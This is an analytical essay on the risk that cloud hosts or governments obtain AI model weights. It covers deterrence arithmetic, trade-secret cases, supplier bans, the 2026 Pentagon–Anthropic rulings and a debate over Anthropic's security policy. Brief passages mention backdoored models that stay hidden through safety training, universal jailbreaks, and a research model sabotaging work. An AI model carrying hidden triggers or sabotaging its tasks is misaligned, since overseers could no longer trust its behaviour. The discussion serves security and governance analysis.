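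The State Department could have judged Microsoft's intentions perfectly and still had its email stolen. The provider's key that Nanos and colleagues found in 2026 would create a similar danger for anyone who kept model weights on that cluster, although copying a large model's weights would be harder than reading email, partly because the files are much bigger.

The risk of theft grows with the number of hosts that hold a model's weights, because a thief needs only one copy. If each host has an independent 2 percent chance per year of an intrusion that reaches the weights, the developer's yearly risk is 2 percent with one host and nearly 10 percent with five (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). But a developer with five hosts can more easily resist pressure from any one of them. A developer can get some of both benefits by spreading its ordinary work across many hosts and keeping its most dangerous model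 with the one or two it has inspected most thoroughly.

Governments can use a partner's access openly, through the law. American courts can order cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad, and can sometimes forbid them to tell the customer. An order for a model's weights would be an extreme use of that power, but the host might have to comply even if its managers objected strongly.

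A host that has only encrypted weights has much less to hand over. The government could still order the host to change its systems, or could go directly to the developer, but both would take longer, and going to the developer would at least alert it. If a data center is in another country, that country's police can also enter it without the owner's consent.

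## What restrains partners, and how far it can be relied on

A partner that can access a developer's weights still has good reasons not to steal them, including the law, its contract, its other customers' trust and any shares it owns in the developer. How far the developer can rely on these restraints depends on whether anyone would notice the theft and whether the penalty would outweigh the gain.

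### Law and contracts

In the United States, a person who steals a trade secret for commercial gain faces up to ten years in prison. A court can fine a company up to $5 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater. The owner can also sue for damages and ask a judge to bar the thief from using it. Model weights should qualify as a trade secret if the developer takes reasonable steps to protect them.

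The threat of prison probably deters partners more than the fines do. An executive who orders a theft risks years in prison for a gain that goes mostly to shareholders, and the engineers who carry it out gain even less. This is a strong reason to doubt that a large American cloud company would organize a theft.

The main American computer-crime statute is less useful against partners. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not violate it when he took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use at work. The court reasoned that the statute doesn't cover people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain. A cloud technician with permission to read a machine's memory might have the same defense, although prosecutors could still charge the technician with stealing trade secrets.

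A hosting contract can fill some of these gaps. It can give the developer a right to inspect the host's records, require the host to report intrusions, or set a fixed payment for a breach. But standard cloud contracts usually limit the host's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Large AI developers negotiate their own terms and rarely publish them in full, so outsiders can't tell how much a host would owe. A developer may also hesitate to sue a company whose machines it still depends on.

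### Partners who took secrets

Companies sometimes steal from their partners. In 2011 the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel was the largest customer of American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company that supplied electronics and software for its turbines. Sinovel owed more than $100 million for past deliveries and had agreed to buy another $700 million in equipment. It recruited an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary, who handed over the software's source code.

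American Superconductor discovered the theft when its staff came across a Sinovel turbine running software they had not released. The company lost more than $1 billion in market value and cut almost 700 jobs. A US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. The judge put American Superconductor's losses at more than $550 million, but the maximum fine was $1.5 million, and Sinovel settled with the company for $57.5 million.

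Sinovel got the code by recruiting an insider, which a stranger could also have done, but the Indian technology company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) used access that came with its work. The American health company Kaiser Permanente had hired TCS to test medical records software made by Epic Systems. TCS staff used an account meant for Kaiser employees to download more than 6,000 of Epic's documents, and TCS used some of the information to compare Epic's product with its own hospital software. Epic learned of this in 2014 from the TCS manager who ran the Kaiser account. A jury awarded Epic $940 million, which the courts later cut to $280 million.

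Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, misused a smaller privilege. T-Mobile, which bought phones from Huawei, let Huawei engineers use its touchscreen-testing robot. In 2013 one of them took part of the robot's arm out of the laboratory overnight. Huawei fired the employees involved and said they had acted on their own. In 2017 a Seattle jury found that Huawei had misappropriated T-Mobile's trade secrets, though not willfully and maliciously, and awarded T-Mobile $4.8 million for breach of contract.

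Amazon's online store is a closer parallel to an AI host, because Amazon both hosts independent sellers and competes with them. In 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon employees had used data about individual sellers to develop Amazon's own products, against company policy. In 2022 the European Commission accepted a binding promise from Amazon not to use sellers' private data to compete with them, and closed its investigation without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. Looking at a seller's sales figures is much less serious than copying a model, and the store is a separate business from Amazon's cloud. Still, the reported misuse required only employees who wanted to do their jobs well and had access to useful data, not a decision by senior managers.

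These cases show that a valuable business relationship doesn't always prevent theft, and that a court may award much less than the victim lost. They can't show how common such theft is, because a lawsuit usually starts only after the victim notices something. Epic learned of the theft from a whistleblower, and American Superconductor discovered it because it happened to inspect the right turbine.

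### Customers' trust

A cloud company also sells to banks, hospitals and governments, which all need to trust it not to read their data. If it stole from one customer, it could lose many others. This can happen quickly. After prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 with destroying documents about its client Enron, other clients left and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later, when little of the firm remained.

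But companies can change auditors more easily than they can move their software to another cloud. Microsoft's cloud revenue kept growing after hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read government email in 2023. Its customers may have been more forgiving because Microsoft had only been careless and had not stolen anything itself. They also had few suppliers of the same size to choose from.

A supplier can also keep its reputation for decades while betraying its customers. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. Some customers grew suspicious, particularly after Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992, but journalists didn't publish the full story until 2020. Fear of losing customers did little to restrain the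 owners, who cared more about intelligence than sales and expected to stay hidden.

### Shares in the developer

An investor that steals from a company it partly owns bears only part of the damage. Suppose a theft moves $10 billion of value from Anthropic to Amazon. Amazon's 14.6 percent stake in Anthropic loses $1.46 billion, but the rest of Amazon gains $10 billion. The stake alone would make the theft unprofitable only if Anthropic lost about seven times what Amazon gained (1 ÷ 0.146 ≈ 6.8). That could happen if the theft became public and customers left Anthropic. It is much less likely if the partner quietly uses the stolen weights to improve its own models, because investors who don't know about a theft won't mark down the shares.

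A stake in the developer restrains a partner more if the partner makes no models and would have to find a buyer for stolen weights. It does not restrain most of the partner's employees, who own little or none of the developer.

Two changes put all of these restraints under strain:

| Restraint | If the partner also competes | If the model becomes far more valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Weaker, because a rival can say it developed the same thing itself | Fines can rise with the value, but prison terms can't rise past their maximum |
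| Contract | Weaker for the same reason | Much weaker if the contract caps what the host owes |
| Customers' trust | About the same | Weaker, because the partner's other business does not grow with the prize |
| Shares in the developer | Much weaker, because the partner may gain what the developer loses | The stake gains value, but so does the stolen copy |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft already compete with the developers they host, and the industry expects its models to become more valuable. A developer that judges these restraints sufficient one year therefore can't assume they still will be three years later, though neither fact means that a partner will steal.

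### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have a precise definition of a partner that would cheat only if it could get away with it. Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied calculations that several parties carry out together without revealing their private data. For example, two banks might want to find the customers they have in common without showing each other their full lists.

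Designers of secure computation protocols usually assumed one of two kinds of adversary. A "semi-honest" party follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A "malicious" party may do anything. Defenses against the first kind are fast but weak, and those against the second were too slow for most practical uses. Aumann and Lindell added a third kind, the covert adversary, which may break any rule but doesn't want to get caught.

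They measure protection by a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a way of cheating has a chance q of success, the honest parties must catch it with a probability of at least ε × q. One way to do this is a spot check. The first party prepares ten scrambled copies of the calculation, and the second opens nine of them at random before using the tenth. If the first party spoils one copy, it escapes only if that copy is left unopened, so the second party catches the cheating 90 percent of the time.

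Their full design also splits each piece of a party's input into random parts, to block a subtler trick. With ℓ copies and m parts, the deterrence factor is

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1 − m))

With three copies and three parts, the chance of detecting a cheat is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. With ten of each, it is about 9/10. A little extra work therefore gives a substantial chance of detection, but a cheat who is not caught may still obtain everything.

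The definition makes no assumption about motives, so it guarantees the same minimum chance of detecting a reckless cheat as a timid one. Motives matter only when someone goes on to conclude that this chance will deter the cheat. Aumann and Lindell support that conclusion with their belief that companies and institutions often can't tolerate the embarrassment of exposure, but they offer no data on how often that is true.

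A simple calculation shows how much detection deterrence requires. Let G be the gain from cheating undetected, L the loss if caught, and p the chance of detection. Cheating does not pay when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

which simplifies to

p > G / (G + L)

As an illustration, if the weights are worth $10 billion to a cloud company and getting caught stealing them would cost it $100 billion, theft loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 10/110, or about 9 percent. If the weights become worth $100 billion and the loss stays the same, the threshold rises to 100/200, or 50 percent. A developer with a 20 percent chance of noticing a theft would be safe in the first case and exposed in the second, although neither its security nor the host's character had changed.

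This formula assumes that a thief who gets caught loses the gain. The simpler rule used earlier, in which theft pays when G > p × L, assumes that the thief keeps it. The difference matters little for a small prize and a great deal for a large one:

| Gain | Loss if caught | Detection needed if the thief loses the gain | Detection needed if the thief keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 billion | 9% | 10% |
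| $100 billion | $100 billion | 50% | 100% |

Aumann and Lindell make the same distinction. Under their strictest definition, a cheat who gets caught learns nothing, and they compare the alternative to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. Stolen weights fall between these cases, because a court can stop a company from selling a product built on them, but the company's engineers keep what they learned. If the thief keeps half of the $100 billion, the chance of detection needed to deter the theft is about 67 percent.

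A developer that notices a theft must still trace it to the host and prove it before the host can be punished. If the developer has an 80 percent chance of noticing that someone has copied its weights, a 50 percent chance of then tracing the copy to the host, and a 50 percent chance of then proving it, the host faces only a 20 percent chance of being punished (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5).

In the basic covert model, the victim may know that its partner cheated but be unable to convince a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that a victim who detects cheating also gets a certificate it can publish as proof. An AI developer could aim for something similar by having a copy of every access record sent immediately to a machine the host doesn't control, because a host that keeps the only records can delete the evidence.

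The host acts on its own estimate of p, so a developer with good monitoring should make sure the host knows about it, without explaining exactly how to evade it. If a developer relies on its host's good incentives but cannot detect a theft, p is close to zero. On these figures, even a $100 billion penalty would then deter almost nobody who wanted the weights.

### Huawei

Governments also have to decide whether to trust suppliers they can't easily do without. They have generally not waited for proof that a supplier meant harm, but they have differed widely in how much weight they gave to its abilities and to foreign law.

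Britain examined Huawei more closely than almost any other customer did. From 2010 Huawei paid for a center in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff inspected its products, and from 2014 a board led by British intelligence officials oversaw the work. In 2019 the board reported serious, systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, but said British experts did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. The inspectors could not be sure that the code they had examined was the code running in British networks.

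In January 2020 the British government classed Huawei as a "high risk vendor." It barred the company from the most sensitive parts of the 5G phone network and limited it to 35 percent of the rest. Its reasons included Huawei's poor engineering, Chinese cyberattacks on Britain, and a 2017 Chinese law under which the state could order the company to help its intelligence services. That July, although Huawei hadn't been caught doing anything new, the government told phone companies to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The United States had restricted Huawei's supply of chips, and British officials thought they could no longer vouch for products built with replacements.

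The first decision was based on what Huawei could do and what it could be legally compelled to do, and the second followed from a loss of confidence in inspection. Neither required showing that Huawei wanted to spy on Britain. Britain's 35 percent limit also offers an alternative to choosing between trusting a supplier and excluding it. Britain assumed that the supplier might one day turn hostile, and limited how much damage it could then do.

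American officials gave more weight to Huawei's conduct and connections. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee urged American companies not to buy from Huawei, largely because it had not fully explained its ties to the Chinese government and Communist Party. The committee's public report did not prove that Huawei had spied through its equipment. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying that equipment and from doing business with most companies that relied on it. Prosecutors later charged Huawei over the T-Mobile robot and other alleged thefts. Evidence of commercial theft is relevant to judging a company's character, but it doesn't establish that the company would spy for a government.

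### Kaspersky

Antivirus software gives its maker access much like a cloud host's. The software can read nearly every file on a customer's computer, send suspicious ones back to the maker, and install updates that the customer never inspects. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove products made by the Russian company Kaspersky.

The department cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, along with Russian laws that could compel the company to help. It was concerned that the Russian government could exploit the access Kaspersky's products provided, with or without the company's cooperation, which made Kaspersky's intentions nearly irrelevant.

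There was also disputed evidence of an actual incident. American newspapers reported in October 2017 that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret files on the home computer of a National Security Agency worker. Kaspersky replied that its software had collected the files automatically because they contained malicious code, that its chief executive had ordered them deleted, and that it had never helped any government spy.

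Congress wrote a ban on federal use into law that December. When Kaspersky challenged it, an appeals court accepted in 2018 that Congress could remove a risk without first finding the company guilty. Kaspersky moved much of its data processing to Switzerland to reassure customers, but in 2024 the Commerce Department still banned its sales in the United States, concluding that nothing less would deal with the risk while Russia had power over the company. A promise or a new data center could change Kaspersky's intentions or where it kept files, but the Russian state could still reach the people who wrote its updates.

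### TikTok

A 2024 law required the video app TikTok to leave Chinese control or lose the services it needed to operate in the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland* lists the vote as 9–0.

The justices began with TikTok's parent, ByteDance, which develops and maintains the app's recommendation system in China. Chinese law requires the company to help with the government's intelligence work and to give the government access to private data the company holds. The justices relied on a foreign adversary's ability to use its control of TikTok to collect data from the app's more than 170 million American users. They accepted the government's inference that China might do so, even if it had not yet done so.

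The case therefore rested on ability and legal compulsion, and very little on what TikTok's managers wanted. China's intentions did matter, because Congress had already classed the country as an adversary. The U.S. Supreme Court also stressed that its decision was narrow. Many companies collect data, but the justices treated TikTok differently because of its scale and its exposure to a foreign adversary.

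ByteDance tried to keep the app by negotiating a security agreement with the government in 2021 and 2022. Officials decided that its proposal would not reduce the risk enough. The law instead required a sale that would end any operational relationship, including cooperation on the recommendation system. Congress wanted to remove China's means of reaching the data, whereas ByteDance had offered rules about using it.

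The same reasoning could apply to American companies. A European government worried about legal compulsion could point out that American courts can order Amazon, Google and Microsoft to hand over data stored in Europe. Whether it treats them like ByteDance still depends on a judgment about intent, in this case the intent of the United States government.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used a similar power against an American company with no foreign owner. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

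In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld one designation that Anthropic had challenged, by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt its use. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The majority thought these facts left the department reasonably unsure that the model would work when needed.

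CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade group, reports that Anthropic argued the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The court's majority read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something, with or without ill will, and looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The majority relied on Anthropic's willingness to enforce its limits as well as its capability, though it did not need to find malice. Every company that trains a model can influence how it behaves, but Anthropic differed because it had said openly that it would not accept certain uses. The decision did not involve any foreign government's power over Anthropic.

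Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to CCIA, she concluded that Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department considers unreasonable.

### The ruling in California

A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached the opposite result on the other designation. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

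The ruling depended largely on what Anthropic could do after delivering a model. The government had first warned that the company might shut Claude down or alter it during a military operation, but the evidence showed that it couldn't. Anthropic had no access to a deployed model, could not see the department's requests, and could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. A delivered model also doesn't change by itself. To change it, the company would have to supply a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test first.

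The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a new version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do the same "if they wanted to." Because Anthropic was not unusual in this respect, the government's case depended on its claim that it could not trust the company, and Lin found no stated basis for suspecting secret sabotage. Officials had also acted as if they trusted Anthropic. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply its models as essential to national security. The day after the designation, a senior official wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

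Lin's point about testing is weaker than the one about access. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behavior. A buyer could therefore test a sabotaged model and find nothing wrong. But this is a reason to worry about every supplier of AI models, as Lin said.

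The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports the government's argument that the designations rest on separate laws. Lin applied a law about an "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system, so she had to ask whether Anthropic was hostile. The judges in Washington were interpreting the phrase "any person" in the other law. They also emphasized the restrictions Anthropic puts into a model before delivery, while Lin emphasized Anthropic's lack of control afterward. Both can be true, since a model can refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

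A cloud host, by contrast, doesn't train the model but has access to it for as long as the model runs on the host's machines. Lin's finding that Anthropic could not reach a delivered model would not help a host accused of being able to copy one.

Supporters of the designation, such as Joel Thayer in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), think the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer is a fellow at a research group that supports President Trump's policies, and he also filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason for calling the first one a security threat.

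The main complaint about the Washington ruling is that it applies a law against spies to an ordinary disagreement. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic told the court that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, note that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

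The critics' objection is serious because a supplier could lose much of its business if it is designated. A developer that lists its cloud host among the attackers it defends against does the host far less harm, since anyone can still buy the host's services. Evidence of bad intent should therefore matter much more to a government deciding whether to exclude a company than to a developer deciding whether to encrypt its weights.

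## The dispute over Anthropic's promise and its cloud partners

Anthropic faced a similar question about its own suppliers in November 2025, nine months before the first of these rulings. A critic argued that Anthropic had promised to protect its models from theft by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that it probably couldn't do so. Two Anthropic employees disagreed. Much of the argument was about what "insider" meant, but the two sides also differed over what cloud companies can do and what they might want.

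### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) tied the security a model required to what it could do. Under version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025, a model had to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard for such a model, it had to find stopgap measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, delete the weights.

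Meeting the standard meant being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." Anthropic listed the attackers it had in mind, and described them in several different ways:

| Attacker | Covered? | Basis of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists | Yes | Purpose |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | Purpose |
| State programs using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | Method |
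| State programs that specifically target Anthropic | No | Choice of target |
| About ten other groups with state-level resources or backing | No | Capability |
| "Basic" insiders | Yes | Access |
| "Sophisticated" insiders | No | Access |
| Insiders working for a state | No | Loyalty |

Anthropic defined two grades of insider in a footnote to the words "internal employees." A basic insider has no access, even temporary, to the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. The labels are misleading because they depend on access, not skill. A junior technician with a login to one of those systems would count as a sophisticated insider.

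Anthropic had amended this footnote that month to exclude more people. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Anthropic (2026) describes the change on its policy page as a minor revision. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the standard.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each kind of dangerous model. A model that helps amateurs make weapons is most dangerous when large numbers of people can use it without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a "universal jailbreak," a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft. It also thought the few employees able to steal the model added little to the risk. With a model that does research, Anthropic worried more about sabotage by the model itself.

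The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a single employee could give everyone the weights by posting them online. It also depends on there being few possible thieves, which is less obvious if they include the staff of three cloud companies.

A reader could easily have missed the exclusions. The summary at the front of Anthropic's policy described the standard simply as protection against "non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights," which would include Amazon if it tried to steal them. Anthropic also undertook to document how its models would meet the standard when they ran in a partner's environment, so it could not exclude a theft just because it happened in a partner's data center.

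### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka runs the online forum LessWrong, where people had been discussing this question for some months. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, set out the case in four steps:

1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, including any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights are in many of those companies' ordinary data centers.
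3. If a senior executive approved a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold the weights.
4. A competent team with that access could copy the weights without much difficulty.

If all four are true, Anthropic was breaking its promise.

The first step requires that none of Anthropic's exclusions apply. Habryka thought the exclusion for about ten highly resourced groups clearly did not apply. He reasoned that a company that owns the machine does not need a novel chain of unknown software flaws, and that if Amazon and Google are capable enough to be on that list, so are many more than ten organizations. The exclusion for insiders was harder to dismiss, and most of the later argument was about it.

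Habryka inferred the second step from the many regions in which Amazon and Google offered Claude, and from Microsoft's announcement that it would offer Claude too. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, because a cloud company can sell a model through its own store and pass the requests on to machines elsewhere.

The third step is also an inference. Habryka suggested that a team could make small changes to the access logs, or divert a request for a new machine to one that it controlled. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof logs in these buildings. Even if it did, it would struggle to confirm that the cameras were pointed at the right machines.

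For the fourth step, Habryka took Anthropic's paper on confidential computing as a sign that the company's hosts did not yet meet the paper's recommendations. Researchers had published cheap physical attacks on Intel and AMD processors a month earlier, and those attacks are better evidence. Another participant objected that Amazon's Nitro system gives no employee a way to read customers' data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of breaking into it. The published review of Nitro mainly supports a claim about administrative commands, so it doesn't refute him.

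In a postscript, Habryka guessed that Microsoft's security was weak enough for many outside groups to reach the weights as well. He said he was not at all confident of this and offered little evidence.

Habryka did not think trusting the cloud companies was especially reckless, and was not even sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. He wanted to know whether the policy constrained Anthropic at all. If it did not, he thought people should stop relying on companies to hold themselves to such policies and look for other ways to govern those companies.

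### How Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered first, writing that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud it used and had made no exception for any of the companies named, though he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May update had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

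Clinton's two answers are compatible, but only the second addresses the cloud provider. Anthropic could apply one standard in every cloud without stopping the providers themselves, if the standard was never meant to stop them.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope because of the May update. He also found it implausible, because he didn't think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and he thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

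Karnofsky's main concern about models at that level was terrorism by individuals or small groups. He thought that preventing it required Anthropic to have security that would keep out most opportunistic thieves, and that a theft by a cloud company would add little to the danger. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would stop, since few such teams are likely to be working for terrorists.

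### Who counts as an insider

Habryka read "insiders" as Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. He had asked somewhere between five and fifteen people, many with some background in computer security, and reported that nobody outside Anthropic shared Karnofsky's reading. He also pointed out that, under Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executive of a competing technology company in return for a promise not to use them and still keep its commitment, because the chief executive would now be an insider.

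Karnofsky replied by citing CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, whose definition of an insider includes anyone with authorized access. He thought the category made sense because such people are hard to guard against wherever they work, and because a company has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. The second reason is less convincing for a partner like Amazon, which chooses and vets its own staff.

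RAND's report on securing weights, which Anthropic's policy cites as guidance, didn't settle the dispute. One participant searched it and found a reference to insider threats "(e.g., company employees)," where the "e.g." suggests that there are other kinds of insiders. Almost everywhere else, RAND discussed only employees.

The text of version 2.2 favors Habryka. The footnote defining the two grades of insider is attached to the phrase "internal employees." When Anthropic explained the May change, it referred to the small number of "employees" who might be able to steal a model. Its requirements for less dangerous models covered insider risk under workforce and suppliers under a separate heading. But Anthropic had also reserved the right to resolve unintentionally ambiguous wording according to the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of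 carrying out the policy. It would aim to clarify such wording in the next update.

The number of people the promise leaves out depends heavily on how "sophisticated insider" is defined. Habryka estimated 50 to 100 people if the term covered only Anthropic's staff, and 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone at the cloud companies with access to the machines. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure because he doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorized access to the weights. He thought more of the insiders would be at Anthropic than outside it.

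This answer revealed a second ambiguity. The footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights," and a technician can have access to a server without permission to see what is on it. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded differently.

By this point there were three readings, and they cover different people:

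| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Anthropic engineer authorized to use the weights | Host's technician with access to the machine only | Host's executive without authorized access who orders a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff with access to the systems (Habryka) | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to the systems | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
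| Anyone, at any company, with authorized access to the weights (Karnofsky) | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

Karnofsky said that the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop included, in his view, partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that this wasn't his decision and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

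That concession matters more than the argument over dictionary definitions. Karnofsky first said the scenario was out of scope, but much of it was in scope under his own definition. Whether Anthropic was keeping its promise then depended on whether an unauthorized person at a host could copy the weights, which was Habryka's original question.

Habryka still wondered whether Anthropic regarded executives such as Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as having authorized access simply because their companies owned the machines. Karnofsky said that several of Habryka's inferences were wrong, but he didn't go through them. He said Anthropic would still treat it as a security incident if someone outside the scope of the standard stole the weights. Habryka accepted that, but the two ended their exchange without agreeing on whether Anthropic was keeping its promise.

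### Capability, intent or wording

Several disagreements were tangled together in this exchange, and better evidence would settle only some of them:

| Question | Habryka | Karnofsky | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a partner's staff be "insiders"? | No | Yes, with authorized access | Wording |
| Could unauthorized staff at a host copy the weights? | Probably, with an executive's support | Probably quite difficult | Capability, including access |
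| Do the hosts have teams for this? | 50% that at least one has a capable team | Doubts that any team has this job | Capability for one, intent for the other |
| Would a host try? | 6% within a year | Unlikely with the AI of 2025 | Intent |
| Would such a theft make a catastrophe much likelier? | Thinks theft by a competitor is worth worrying about | No, at that level of AI | Consequences |

Habryka and Karnofsky may both have been right on the third question, because Habryka was estimating whether a team had the ability to extract a model's weights, while Karnofsky was doubting that any team had been assigned to do it. A large cloud company employs people who break into its own systems to test them. These people could probably extract the weights, but that doesn't mean anyone has asked them to steal from customers.

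Habryka estimated a 6 percent chance that, within the next year, Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider it worth the risk to try to take a competitor's weights by a method like this. If the three are equally likely to try and decide independently, that is about 2 percent each (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06). He thought the scandal would be about as big as the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. That scandal was enormous, but the case shows that large companies sometimes take such risks.

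Multiplying the two estimates to get a 3 percent chance of a competent attempt would probably count the same doubt twice, because a company without a capable team is less likely to think an attempt worthwhile. If only a company with such a team would try, the 6 percent already allows for the chance that none of them has one. The chance of an attempt, given that at least one of them does, would be 12 percent (0.06 ÷ 0.5).

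Both numbers are one person's guesses, and neither is easy to check, since a successful theft might never become public.

The 6 percent also has no bearing on whether Anthropic kept its promise. Anthropic said it would be highly protected against certain attackers' attempts, which is a claim about what would happen if they tried. A bank that advertises a burglar-proof vault has made a false claim if burglars could open it, even if none ever try. The chance of an attempt matters for deciding how much Anthropic should spend on closing the gap.

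### From promises to recommendations

Karnofsky told Habryka that he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise this point. He had also come to think that the policy was too detailed, because it was hard to know in advance which measures would matter most.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed much of the previous version's detail and has no list of attackers that the company promises to stop. For models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

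Anthropic reasoned that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stops to improve its security while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the world may be no safer. This argument is more persuasive about pausing development than about describing security, because a company can accurately state whom its defenses would stop, whatever its competitors do.

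The earlier promise was firmer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first policy in 2023 committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, and versions 2.0 to 2.2 kept that commitment. But version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

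Version 3.0 keeps some firm commitments, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If its competitors can all make such an argument, it will also try to match them. Neither commitment mentions cloud companies or espionage teams.

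### Exempting companies under a shared regime

The new policy includes a rule that could cover cloud partners. For AI that can dramatically speed up research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, strong enough to stop the most capable plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies bound by such a regime would not have to defend their weights against one another.

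This exempts a company because of the rules it operates under, rather than because it is weak or friendly. It makes most sense as an argument about consequences. If regulators required Google to keep safeguards on every powerful model it had, a stolen copy of Claude would be less likely to cause a catastrophe at Google than in the hands of a criminal group. Anthropic would still have lost its most valuable asset to a competitor, but the policy is meant to address catastrophes rather than commercial losses.

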